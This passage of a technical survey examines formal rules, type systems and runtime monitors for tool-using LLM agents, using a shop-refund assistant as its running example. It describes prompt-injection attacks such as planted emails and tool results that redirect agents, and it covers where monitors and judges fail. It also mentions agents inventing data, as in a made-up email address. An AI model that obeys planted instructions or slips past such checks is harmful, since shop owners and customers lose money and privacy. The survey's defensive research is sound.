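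The two approaches are close, because a program can translate many trace rules into a machine with a fixed number of states, and those states can serve as the stages in a type like `Case`. *Sapien* translates rules written as regular expressions, a notation for sequences, choices and repetitions. For the user who wants to refund whoever paid them last week, its rule requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then allows payments only to a sender and for an amount in that list. Under the assumption that an attacker fully controls the agent, Sapien's rules excluded 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they excluded 62–85%, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools.

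A monitor can block forbidden actions but cannot make an agent take required ones. If planted text persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no call for Sapien to block.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, use a simpler form of rule with a trigger, a check and a response. In their notation, the shop's rule could be:

```
rule @refund_after_return
trigger issue_refund
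check   !parcel_arrived
enforce stop
end
```

Instead of stopping, a rule can ask the user, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. The language has no built-in way to say that one action must come before another. A programmer writes each predicate as a Python function, which can look through the earlier steps, so any condition about history appears only in that function's code.

The tests covered three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run Python in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

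The rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions that a simulated household robot carried out from up to 79% in some categories to zero. One rule, for instance, stops the robot from pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. The robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds. The results are good, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and most of the rules concern a single action.

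### Agent-C

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, makes order part of the rule language. In its style, the shop's rule reads:

```
before(issue_refund(order = o), True,
       f: check_parcel(order = p),
       p == o && output(f) == "arrived")
```

Before every refund, the agent must have called `check_parcel` for the same order and received the result "arrived". `True` means the rule has no exceptions. Rules can also query the shop's records, for example to find out how the customer paid.

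When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and rules into a first-order formula. The solver Z3 then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to the last acceptable piece of text instead of starting over.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and Agent-C allows a call, the trace with that call added also satisfies them. The proof assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime, so it doesn't rule out the stale-authorisation problem. For rules that require a later action, such as closing every opened file, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but it can't make the model take that action.

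The tests used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 malicious scenarios for each. These are the retail results:

| Model | Protection | Runs that obeyed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules | Malicious goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
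| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

The 100% is again by design. The rise in completed tasks is more interesting, but part of it may come from the scoring, because a task counts only if the agent also obeyed the rules. An unprotected agent that solves a task but skips the identity check gets no credit. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for the comparison themselves. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B (38.7% against 35.8%). With that model, Agent-C lengthened the average task from 333 to 480 seconds.

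A guarantee that an agent follows a formal rule can still fail to achieve the rule's purpose. As printed, the formal version of the retail refund rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", even if the card isn't already on the customer's account. An attacker's card would pass unless another check confirms whose card it is.

### Robots and branching futures

A robot's plan can turn out differently each time it is carried out, so *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supplements LTL with computation tree logic (CTL), which describes a tree of possible futures. In CTL, `AG safe` means that every state on every branch is safe, and `EF done` means that at least one branch reaches the goal.

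SENTINEL checks a household robot's plan against the safety rules, then runs the robot several times in a simulator, merges the runs into a tree and checks the tree too. GPT-5.5 reached the goal safely in 86.9% of its plans and 51.7% of its simulated runs. The two stages used different simulators and tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But some dangers, such as a phone getting wet while the robot moves it, appear only when the robot acts.

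Zhan and colleagues also compared the formal check with a language model acting as judge, which missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. When an agent used the results to revise its plans, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the formal check and 5.2 with the judge. SENTINEL examines only a sample of runs, so it can find violations but cannot rule them out.

### Which notation suits which rule

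Barke and Murali match a range of agent rules to logics and type systems. Applied to the shop, some of their pairings look like this:

| Rule | Suitable notation |
|---|---|
| A refund meets the tool's precondition | first-order logic |
| The assistant authenticates a customer before retrieving the order | LTL |
| A confirmation matches the request and works only once | session types |
| Spending stays within the budget | trace logic with counting |
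| A sub-agent has no permission that its parent lacks | permission logic |
| Text from an unreliable source does not affect the result | HyperLTL, which compares runs |
| The probability of an unsafe state is at most ε | probabilistic temporal logic |
| The agent drops a belief once evidence contradicts it | dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of changing knowledge |
| The reply comes within n seconds | timed logic |

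They argue that the choice of notation should depend mainly on which algorithms exist for it, since anyone who only wants to state a rule can do so in English. For example, enforcing a budget requires adding up numbers. As *SoK* (2026) notes, the basic backward-looking form of LTL cannot do this, while a type such as `Budget n` or a running total in a monitor does it easily.

The constraints in the last four rows are difficult to express in an ordinary signature because it describes one call at a time. Suppose the owner wants the advertising at the bottom of a customer's email to have no effect on the refund. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs that differ only in the advertising, but a monitor observes just one. Labels on data can enforce a stricter rule that nothing derived from the advertising reaches the refund tool. Comparing two runs directly is harder with a language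 model because its answer may change even when the input does not.

A single run also provides little evidence about a probability. Zhan and colleagues point out that we have no workable mathematical model of a language model's outputs from which to calculate that probability. The shop could estimate it by testing. If 3,000 independent runs produce no wrong refund, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, but only for customers like those in the test, not for attackers, who choose their requests deliberately.

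A monitor cannot observe a model's beliefs, so rules about beliefs have to be rewritten as rules about records. For example, if the warehouse reports that a parcel has arrived and then corrects the report, the monitor can block a refund that the latest record does not support.

LTL can specify the order of actions but not real-time deadlines. A robot that turns the stove off the next morning still obeys the LTL rule "If the stove is on, the robot must eventually turn it off." Metric temporal logic adds deadlines. SENTINEL leaves out timed rules because its simulators do not model time accurately enough, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a first-order version of metric temporal logic to recorded tool calls. A monitor can raise an alarm when a deadline is near, but it cannot keep the deadline from passing.

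### One run, two event logs

A rule about a trace depends on how somebody turned the run into a trace. Barke and Murali give the example of a rule that no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a resource and passes it to a sub-agent. In the shop, the resource could be the right to handle order 17. Two logs of this run are equally reasonable:

| Log A | Log B |
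|---|---|
| parent acquires order 17 | parent acquires order 17 |
| parent releases order 17 | sub-agent acquires order 17 |
| sub-agent acquires order 17 | sub-agent releases order 17 |
| sub-agent releases order 17 | parent releases order 17 |

Log A satisfies the rule and log B violates it, although the agents did the same things. Barke and Murali conclude that the method of producing the log needs its own precise definition. Otherwise, a developer could fix a violation by changing the logging code. Linear types settle this question in the program, because the parent no longer has the order after passing it to the sub-agent.

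A log can also leave out the event that matters. If it records only emails read and sent, an agent that leaks a password between reading one email and sending another still obeys every rule about email. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding any action that the specification does not mention. This works only if every action passes through the monitor.

### One language for every rule

With so many notations, it is tempting to look for one that covers them all. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, argue that a dependently typed language such as Lean can do this. LTL cannot describe the nested data in a tool call or compare values from different steps. Solvers such as Z3 handle data well but generally cannot carry out proofs by induction, which rules about loops often need. Lean can do both, and it can also define temporal rules. With a suitable type of events, the shop's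 rule is short:

```
def RefundsAfterArrival (t : List Event) : Prop :=
  ∀ i o a, t[i]? = some (.refund o a) →
    ∃ j, j < i ∧ t[j]? = some (.arrived o)
```

Every refund of order o at position i has an arrival of the same order at some earlier position j.

One of their examples against LTL is that it cannot require a later test run to match every edit to a program. This is true only if each edit needs a test of its own, because LTL cannot keep an unlimited count. LTL can require that some test follow each edit, with `G (edit → F test)`.

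The argument about what Lean can express is otherwise sound, but stating a rule is easier than checking it. A short program can test whether a finished trace obeys `RefundsAfterArrival`. Showing that a plan obeys it whatever the tools return requires a proof, and no algorithm can find one for every statement Lean can express. Fonseca chose liquid types, which are less expressive, because a solver finds the proofs. Agent-C and SENTINEL also rely on automatic procedures.

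Lean4AgenticRL uses Lean to score agents during training. Like Lean4Agent, it relies on language models to write the conditions and judge some of them. These models also divide the trace into stages. Another model reviewed this division and found an error rate of 6.2%, mostly at steps that could belong to either of two stages. Lean cannot correct such errors because it receives only the resulting division.

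The shop needs little of Lean's extra power. A small set of states and a running total are enough to represent identity checks, single-use confirmations and budgets, and a monitor can check these in milliseconds. Lean is more useful for proving once that the monitor implements the written rule, as Sankar and colleagues proved for their evaluator.

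## Translating plain-language rules and requests into typed conditions

Every check so far starts from a rule that is already a formula and from facts that are already data. A shop begins with neither. The owner writes rules in English and customers write requests in their own words, which makes two translations necessary:

```
"No refund before the return has arrived."   →   Arrived o
"Please refund my last order."               →   order 17, 100 euros
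```

The shop translates its rules once and can check the result before the assistant starts work, but a mistake in that translation affects every later refund. Requests have to be translated with each new message, while a customer waits.

### What changes when a rule becomes a formula

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) translated two rules by hand for an assistant that reschedules meetings. One rule required the assistant to promptly tell all other attendees when it changes an event. In the formal version, one `send_email` to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event`. This replaces "promptly" with a requirement about order and sets no time limit. The formula also doesn't cover the email's content, so a blank message to everyone would satisfy it.

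The other rule, on privacy, lets a notification give the event's time, place, title and description, but no private information, such as the user's reason for the change, unless the user allows it. In the formal version, an event's details are private from anyone not attending, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. This stops the assistant from telling colleagues that a meeting moved because of a medical appointment. But if the user typed the reason into the meeting's description, the formal version lets every attendee read it, which the original rule seems to forbid.

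### Generating and proving access-policy code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, automated the translation of rules. From a rule in plain language and a description of the agent, a language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. A model also writes the constraints that the function must meet, as preconditions and postconditions. For the shop's first two rules, the result could look like this:

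```
def allow_refund(returned: bool, amount: int, total: int) -> bool:
    Ensures(Implies(Result(), returned and amount <= total))
    return returned and amount <= total
```

`Ensures` states the postcondition: if the function returns true, the parcel has arrived and the amount fits.

VeriGuard then refines both parts in three stages. First, a model writes questions for the user about ambiguities and hidden assumptions. If no user is available, another component picks the most plausible reading. Next, a model writes test cases and revises the code until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, a Python verifier, tries to prove that the code meets its constraints. If the proof fails, Nagini's error message or counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt.

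Miculicich and colleagues tested the system on Agent Security Bench, in which attackers plant instructions in prompts, tool results or the agent's memory. They compared it with a simpler defence, in which a language model reads the rule and judges each action directly. Both defences stopped every attack, but they differed in how many tasks the agent completed:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, model as judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
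|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Part of VeriGuard's lead may come from how it handles refusals. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 44.6% of tasks when it only halted the forbidden tool call, and 63.3% when it also told the agent which rule the call broke and asked for a new plan. The proofs made no measurable difference to security. The attack success rate started at 53.5%, fell to about 10% once a model had written the policy code, and reached zero before the verification stage. A proof would matter for cases the tests miss, and this benchmark evidently contained none.

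On a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made the right decision every time. On a test of rules for web agents, it was right in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases, compared with 98.4% for AGrail, a rival system.

### The gap between formula and intent

VeriGuard proves that the code satisfies the constraints, but a language model wrote both. Suppose the shop's owner allows returns "within 30 days" and means 30 days from delivery. If the model counts from the order date in both the code and the constraint, Nagini will accept the code, and the assistant will refuse returns made within 30 days of delivery but more than 30 days after the order. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking that the constraints match what the user intended.

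Another proof could not remove this dependence, because proving that a formula matches the owner's meaning would require a formal statement of that meaning, and the same question would arise about the new statement. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which uses translation to check ordinary programs, therefore calls its result "formal program reasoning" and does not claim end-to-end verification. The missing frame condition in Meijer's file-deletion task was a mismatch between formula and meaning, since the destructive plan satisfied the contract.

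A wrong formula can also be too strict, and a test may not reveal the error. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate 88 rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar, Amazon's access-policy language. Cedar's own tools checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and another model judged whether the translation kept the rules' meaning. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, the new rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary-task runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

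They read this as a sign that their translation covers more of the rules than an earlier hand-written version, which covered 23. They may be right. The two rules that blocked the most calls require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change, and the recorded agents had apparently done neither. But a translation that banned all changes would have scored at least as well, because the test measured how much the rules block and did not check whether an agent could do its job under them.

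A formula can also be correct but incomplete. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts of the benchmark's written rules that a check on tool calls can enforce. Their Lean check let through no call that the formalised rules forbid, but a language model that compared the calls with the full written rules still found a violation in 6.5% of conversations, versus 9.7% without the check. Some of those violations may not be real, because the language model sometimes overlooks evidence available to the Lean check.

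### How often translations are right

Measuring the accuracy of a translation requires a trusted reference. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used 200 sets of requirements with independently prepared Cedar policies. Cedar's tools can compare two policies over every possible request rather than a sample of test cases. When a model translated the requirements directly, 66.0% of its policies were equivalent to the reference, compared with 89.0% when using AutoCedar.

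AutoCedar breaks the job into pieces small enough to review. A model first proposes the vocabulary, such as the kinds of user and the fields of each record. It then writes one short condition per requirement, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves or rejects each condition. A program uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and the largest set it may allow. The model then writes the policy, and Cedar's tools return a counterexample if the policy falls outside those limits.

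On another benchmark, which supplied the limits in advance, AutoCedar produced a policy that met them in all 221 tasks. This suggests that most of the remaining errors come from misinterpreting the requirements.

Misreadings in the vocabulary are the hardest to detect later. In one example, a musician lets her band members download her new album. If the vocabulary gives each user a role, the condition becomes `role == "band member"`, and members of any band may download it. No later check can find the mistake, because they all use the same vocabulary. The shop's field `returned` has the same risk, because people can disagree about what counts as arrived.

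*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a translation service of this kind that Amazon sells, called Automated Reasoning checks. The service checks what a chatbot tells customers about a company's rules. Models first translate the rule document into logical formulas. When the chatbot answers a question, models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

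The service can have three models translate each exchange independently. A solver compares the results, and the service approves the answer only if all three agree in meaning. An and colleagues tested this on 563 answers, three times each, using rule translations that nobody had reviewed:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
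|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three translations that agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Three language-model judges that agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

Amazon reports a "soundness" of 99.4% for the version with three translations. Soundness here is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, of which there were 10, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. A customer who has just received an approved answer would care more about the share of approvals that were wrong, which is about one in eighteen (last column). Requiring the translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones, so much of the gain in soundness comes from approving fewer answers.

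When an answer fails the check, the service returns the cases in which it would be true and those in which it would be false, which a model can use to revise the answer. With the rules of six businesses, three rounds of revision by a model raised the share of answers the service itself approved from 9% to 46%.

### Translating back into English

One way to check a formula when no reference exists is to translate it back into plain language and then into a formula again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A solver found that the two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a model identified the faulty step and repaired it, which raised the share of matches to between 79% and 95%.

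One of the researchers then judged 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's result. The rule's meaning was captured by 13 of the 14 formulas that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four were mostly right, with one detail wrong in each. A failed comparison was therefore usually a false alarm about the first formula, and the sample is too small to show that passing makes a formula more reliable.

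The method can also miss errors in the first formula. Suppose the shop's rule is "No refund before the return has arrived, unless the item was damaged in transit", and the first formula omits the exception. The English version made from that formula also omits it, as does the second formula, so the two formulas match despite the error.

The owner would probably notice the missing words if she saw the formula in English. Amazon's service generates an English version for reviewers who cannot read formulas. It fills fixed templates such as "if ... then ..." instead of using a language model to paraphrase, because a model's paraphrase might hide the error that the reviewer needs to see.

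### Human review

An and colleagues tested the effect of review on Ryanair's customer-service rules. Before review, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several hours of human work on the formulas, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reviewers had seen some of the test cases while they worked, and only about a third were entirely new.

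Some of the problems were in the document itself. Passengers can get a refund under it if a flight is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether those who took the flight anyway qualify, and only the airline can settle that.

Other problems came from exceptions in a different part of the document. One passage rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later passage grants refunds in special cases, including for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The translation turned these into two separate rules:

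```
flight operated and passenger did not travel   →   no refund
airline denied boarding                        →   refund
```

A passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that then departed meets both conditions, so the solver reported the situation as impossible and identified the two rules. This led the reviewers to the missing exception. The solver would warn about a lost exception only if its absence made rules contradict each other.

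Clarifying a rule helps even without a solver. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks contracts against a company's requirements. A language model given the original wording judged 76.1% of cases correctly, and adding a more explicit version of each rule raised this to 84.4%.

### Learning from examples

An owner who can't read a formula can still judge whether a particular refund was right. Amazon's service relies on this ability. A solver generates test cases from the formulas, and a reviewer who disagrees with a result has found an error in the translation.

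*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises rules that experts wrote for AgentSpec, using agent runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules misjudge, searches for conditions that distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, and tries small changes to the rules. It keeps the best change and repeats the process.

In one example, the first rule flags every program that makes a network call. This wrongly stops nine safe programs that only contact a package manager, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The new rule still misses a program that steals a password through a different kind of call. AutoSpec then adds a second rule, which flags any program that reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

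Ma and colleagues score the rules with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of unsafe runs caught. A perfect score is 1. The experts' rules scored 0.698 on code-running agents and 0.493 on a simulated household robot, and the revised rules scored 0.980 and 0.933. The robot figure looks too high, because its error counts cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so they must include runs that AutoSpec learned from. When Ma and colleagues held out 30% of the runs for testing, the scores were 0.957 and 0.842. A language model given ten labelled examples scored 0.813 and 0.881 in the main comparison, so it isn't clear that the learned rules are more accurate for the robot. But they are easier to inspect and correct, and ten practitioners rated them far higher for both.

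AutoSpec can only combine predicates that somebody has already programmed, and each of these tests had between 16 and 24 of them. If the shop's owner rejects refunds for cameras that customers have visibly used, and no predicate records the camera's condition, AutoSpec cannot learn the rule, however many examples it is given.

### Access policies for a single request

Because a general-purpose assistant receives requests that no developer foresaw, Tsai and Bagdasarian propose having a language model write a new access policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the request, the tools' documentation, example policies and whatever context the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, an assistant for a Linux computer, the trusted context was the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. The prototype withheld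 the contents of emails and files from the model because an attacker could have written them.

For each tool, the model states whether the assistant may use it, what condition the arguments must meet, and why. In one example, Alice asks the assistant to fetch her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The resulting policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending one if Alice is the sender, the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent". Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against these conditions, so a hostile email cannot bypass them by manipulating the assistant. If the code refuses an action, the assistant receives the stated reason and can try something else.

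In this example, the conditions don't fully match the intent. The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of users from work, but the condition accepts any address at work.com. The condition on the subject line also prevents Alice's assistant from sending a reply with the subject "Re: Server down" to an urgent email. Conseca relies on experts to check that the reasons match the conditions, and a developer can also ask the user to approve the policy first. But few people would keep reading the policies carefully if every request produced a new one.

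Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 tasks five times each. On average, the assistant completed 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. To test security, they planted one email asking the assistant to forward messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A test with a single planted email is little evidence of how well Conseca would resist a determined attacker.

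Hiding untrusted text from the model also limits the policies it can write. If Alice asks the assistant to do what her manager's email says, the model has to decide what to allow without reading the email. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it would permit an excessive number of emails if each one were acceptable on its own. Sapien's rules about the order of calls for a particular request partly address this.

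### From a message to an order number

For requests, the usual tool is output constrained to a schema, a description of the fields a reply must contain and the type of each. While the model generates its reply, the surrounding software excludes any next piece of text that would break the schema. A schema for refunds could be:

```
{ "order": integer, "amount": integer }
```

A completed reply then always has an order number and an amount, both whole numbers, but the schema does not determine their values.

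Suppose Ana has bought two things from the shop, first a camera for 100 euros (order 17) and later a kettle for 40 euros (order 21). She sent the kettle back to exchange it for a larger one. Yesterday she returned the camera too, and today she writes, "Please refund my last order." She means the camera, because she sent it back last. The model takes "last" to mean the most recent purchase and returns:

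```
{ "order": 21, "amount": 40 }
```

This fits the schema. Order 21 exists and belongs to Ana, its parcel has arrived, and 40 is no more than the total. `issue_refund` receives valid proofs of both its conditions, and the shop refunds the wrong item. If the kettle had still been in Ana's kitchen, the condition `Arrived` would have stopped the refund. The typed rules catch a misread request only when the wrong value also breaks a rule.

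VeriGuard depends on the same step, since a language model extracts the arguments for its verified function. The instructions for the model that writes the function illustrate this extraction with a request to email alex@example.com and someone called Dona, without giving Dona's address. The sample answer lists dona@example.com as the second recipient. This address is well-formed but made up, and a verified rule allowing only addresses at example.com would accept it.

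Agents also name records that belong to somebody else. Sankar and colleagues' system stopped 268 calls involving an order or other record that did not belong to the customer. An ownership rule catches those calls, but it cannot catch a mix-up between two of Ana's own orders.

Some systems record how sure the model is. In *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026), a model estimates the probability that each predicate holds for a request and its reply, and a separate program applies the rules to these probabilities. On the benchmark XSTest, the unprotected model complied with 22.0% of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 6.0% when one model both read the text and applied the rules, and to 0.5% when the two jobs were separated. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain. Separating the jobs also lets a developer see whether a mistake came from the model's reading of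 the text or from the rules.

The shop can reduce the number of values the model has to supply. A program can look up Ana's returned orders and restrict the schema to 17 and 21, which rules out other customers' orders. It can also take the amount from the record. The records don't show whether Ana meant the camera or the kettle, so the program can ask her, "Refund 40 euros for the kettle, order 21?" Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact call proposed and to the state of the records at that moment, and accept it only once, so a yes to one refund cannot authorise another. Ana has to answer one more message, but she can quickly spot an error in it, which few shop owners could do with a formula.

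## Conditions that only a judgement about language can decide

The shop's third rule is that no reply may humiliate the customer. The assistant can't use the order record to check whether a draft follows this rule. It can't ask Ana either, because it would have to show her the draft.

### A name without a definition

In a signature, the rule looks much like the conditions on refunds:

```
axiom Humiliating : Customer → Text → Prop

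send_email : (c : Customer) → (t : Text) →
             ¬ Humiliating c t → Receipt
```

The symbol `¬` means "not", and `axiom` tells Lean to accept something without a definition or proof. The tool now takes a customer instead of an address, because whether a text is humiliating depends on who reads it. Lean accepts both lines, but no program can call the tool. `Humiliating` has no definition, so `by decide` has nothing to calculate, and no proof of `¬ Humiliating c t` exists for any text, including "Thank you for your order."

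The owner could define the predicate as a list of banned words. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues call such a rule syntactic, because a program can check it by matching patterns in the text, and contrast it with semantic rules, which concern meaning (*LLM Censorship*, 2023). A list that included "idiots" would stop an email confirming the purchase of a book with that word in its title, but would allow a condescending sentence such as "Most of our customers manage to find the power button."

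The owner could instead define a humiliating email as one that makes its reader feel humiliated. This is close to what she means, but nobody can check it until the customer has read the email. She could also define it by a vote of five staff members. That definition is precise, but it replaces the customer's reaction with the staff's opinion.

Particular texts are still often easy to judge. Most people would recognise the remark about the power button as an insult without being able to define humiliation. A language model can make the same kind of judgement, with some errors. Barke and Murali say a developer can either ask the model to judge each case or have it write a program that implements the predicate. The program is easier to inspect but is likely to have the same faults as the word list. In their view, language models have made such predicates easy to evaluate but hard to trust.

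### Meijer's argument about "safe"

The predicate `IsSafe` in Meijer's signature for a safe chatbot has the same gap. In the transcript of his talk, which AI Engineer published, he argues that nobody can prove an answer safe. His argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who wants to prove that an answer is safe needs a formal statement of what "safe" means.
2. Safety is not a mathematical property of a text, so there is no such statement.
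3. The proof is therefore impossible, which is why companies use language models as judges or train the judgement into a model's weights.

Lean can prove statements about an undefined predicate if someone supplies assumptions about it. Suppose the owner writes forty standard replies and assumes that none of them humiliates anyone. Lean can then prove that a program which sends only those replies never sends a humiliating one. A proof needs either a definition of the predicate or an assumption about it, and if that definition or assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

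The second step holds for arbitrary text but fails for some restricted kinds. Whether a reply is on the list of forty is a mathematical property, and so is whether an email contains another customer's order number. Barke and Murali similarly think that formal specifications can express some social harms, perhaps including violations of privacy or fairness, but not all. Their counterexample is a ban on graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture.

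Nobody can prove from the text alone that a freely written email is not humiliating. Meijer therefore checks actions instead of words. He considers offensive answers bad but says that they are "just words" until a human acts on them. Separating words from actions doesn't work for the shop, because sending an email is an action and the text is one of its arguments. A plan checker can prove that the assistant writes only to Ana and only once, but the harm would come from the email's text.

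### A judge's verdict as evidence

The type can keep its undefined predicate if the program has another source of evidence. That source can be a learned judge, meaning a language model or classifier that decides whether the predicate holds:

```
opaque approves : Customer → Text → Bool    -- the judge's verdict

axiom judge_right : ∀ c t,
  approves c t = true → ¬ Humiliating c t

def trySend (c : Customer) (t : Text) : Option Receipt :=
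  if h : approves c t = true then
    some (send_email c t (judge_right c t h))
  else none
```

`opaque` means that Lean's proofs can rely on the verdict being a yes or a no, but not on how the judge reaches it. `judge_right` is the assumption that the judge never approves a humiliating text. `trySend` works like `tryRefund`. Lean's check establishes that it sends nothing the judge has rejected and that, if `judge_right` is true, none of its emails humiliates a customer.

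But `judge_right` is almost certainly false, because every judge makes mistakes. Lean can't detect this, because it has no other information about `Humiliating`. The assumption becomes dangerous when a developer adds more facts. Suppose a customer complains about an email that the judge approved, and the developer records both the approval and the complaint as axioms. Together they contradict `judge_right`, and in Lean a contradiction proves every statement, including 120 ≤ 100, so a mistaken assumption about emails could let an excessive refund through.

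It is safer to name the condition after what the program really checks:

```
def Approved (c : Customer) (t : Text) : Prop :=
  approves c t = true
```

If `send_email` requires `Approved c t`, the proof needs no assumption about humiliation. The owner can separately measure how often approved emails humiliate people.

The code also relies on the judge always giving the same verdict on the same text. A language model might not, so the program should call the judge once for each text and store the verdict. Otherwise an assistant that kept resubmitting a rejected draft might eventually get it approved.

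### Sentences as types

Linguists have used dependent types to represent the meaning of sentences since the 1980s, so their work is an obvious place to look for the missing definition. Bekki (2025), in *A Proof-theoretic Investigation of Natural Language Semantics*, traces the approach from a 1986 paper by Göran Sundholm, through Aarne Ranta's book *Type-Theoretical Grammar* (1994), to Bekki's own framework, dependent type semantics (DTS). In DTS, "Every student is tall" becomes a type:

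```
(u : (x : entity) × student x) → tall (π₁ u)
```

The part before the arrow is the type of pairs that consist of an entity and a proof that it is a student. `π₁ u` is the entity, the first half of the pair. The sentence is true if there is a function that turns every such pair into a proof that the student is tall.

This notation can handle pronouns that are awkward in simpler logics. The standard example is "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", and a shop might write "Every customer who returns an item gets a refund for it." If a translator renders "an item" as "there is an item" in first-order logic, "it" falls outside the part of the formula where the item has a name. With dependent types, the evidence that a customer has returned an item contains the item, so "it" can refer to that part of the evidence:

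```
(u : (x : entity) × (y : entity) ×
     (customer x × item y × returned x y))
  → refunded (π₁ u) (π₁ (π₂ u))
```

Here `π₁ u` is the customer and `π₁ (π₂ u)` is the item. In DTS, a proof search looks for what a pronoun could refer to during type checking, and it may find more than one candidate. In *Formalizing Formal Semantics*, Chatzikyriakidis and Talman (2026) built a small program of this kind. In one case it finds two possible objects and picks the first, which they describe as an implementation choice, not an explanation of what the speaker meant. Such a program would have the same problem with Ana's "last order".

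DTS describes how the meanings of words combine, but it leaves `student` and `tall` as undefined constants. It would also give "No reply humiliates the customer" an exact logical structure, but would leave `humiliates` undefined, just as `Humiliating` is undefined in the signature of `send_email`.

Insults are often implied, and linguists can formalise some implications. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman's Formal Atlas, a collection of theories of meaning with proofs in Rocq, includes an example in which a speaker describes zero, one or two objects with "none", "some" or "all". Taken literally, "some" fits one object and two objects equally well. But a speaker who meant both would probably have said "all", so a listener who considers this gives one object a probability of 3/4 and two objects 1/4. Similar reasoning explains why "Some customers read the manual" can be insulting. The calculation requires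 a complete list of the possible situations and of everything the speaker might have said, and nobody could write one for an ordinary email.

These theories also cover little real text so far. Of the 230 works and ideas listed in the Atlas, 43 have proof files. The first formalised version of Richard Montague's grammar of English, a founding work in the field, misstated two of his clauses and needed correction, although Rocq had accepted the proofs. According to *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), earlier systems that turn grammar into logic are designed for curated sentences rather than the text that language models generate.

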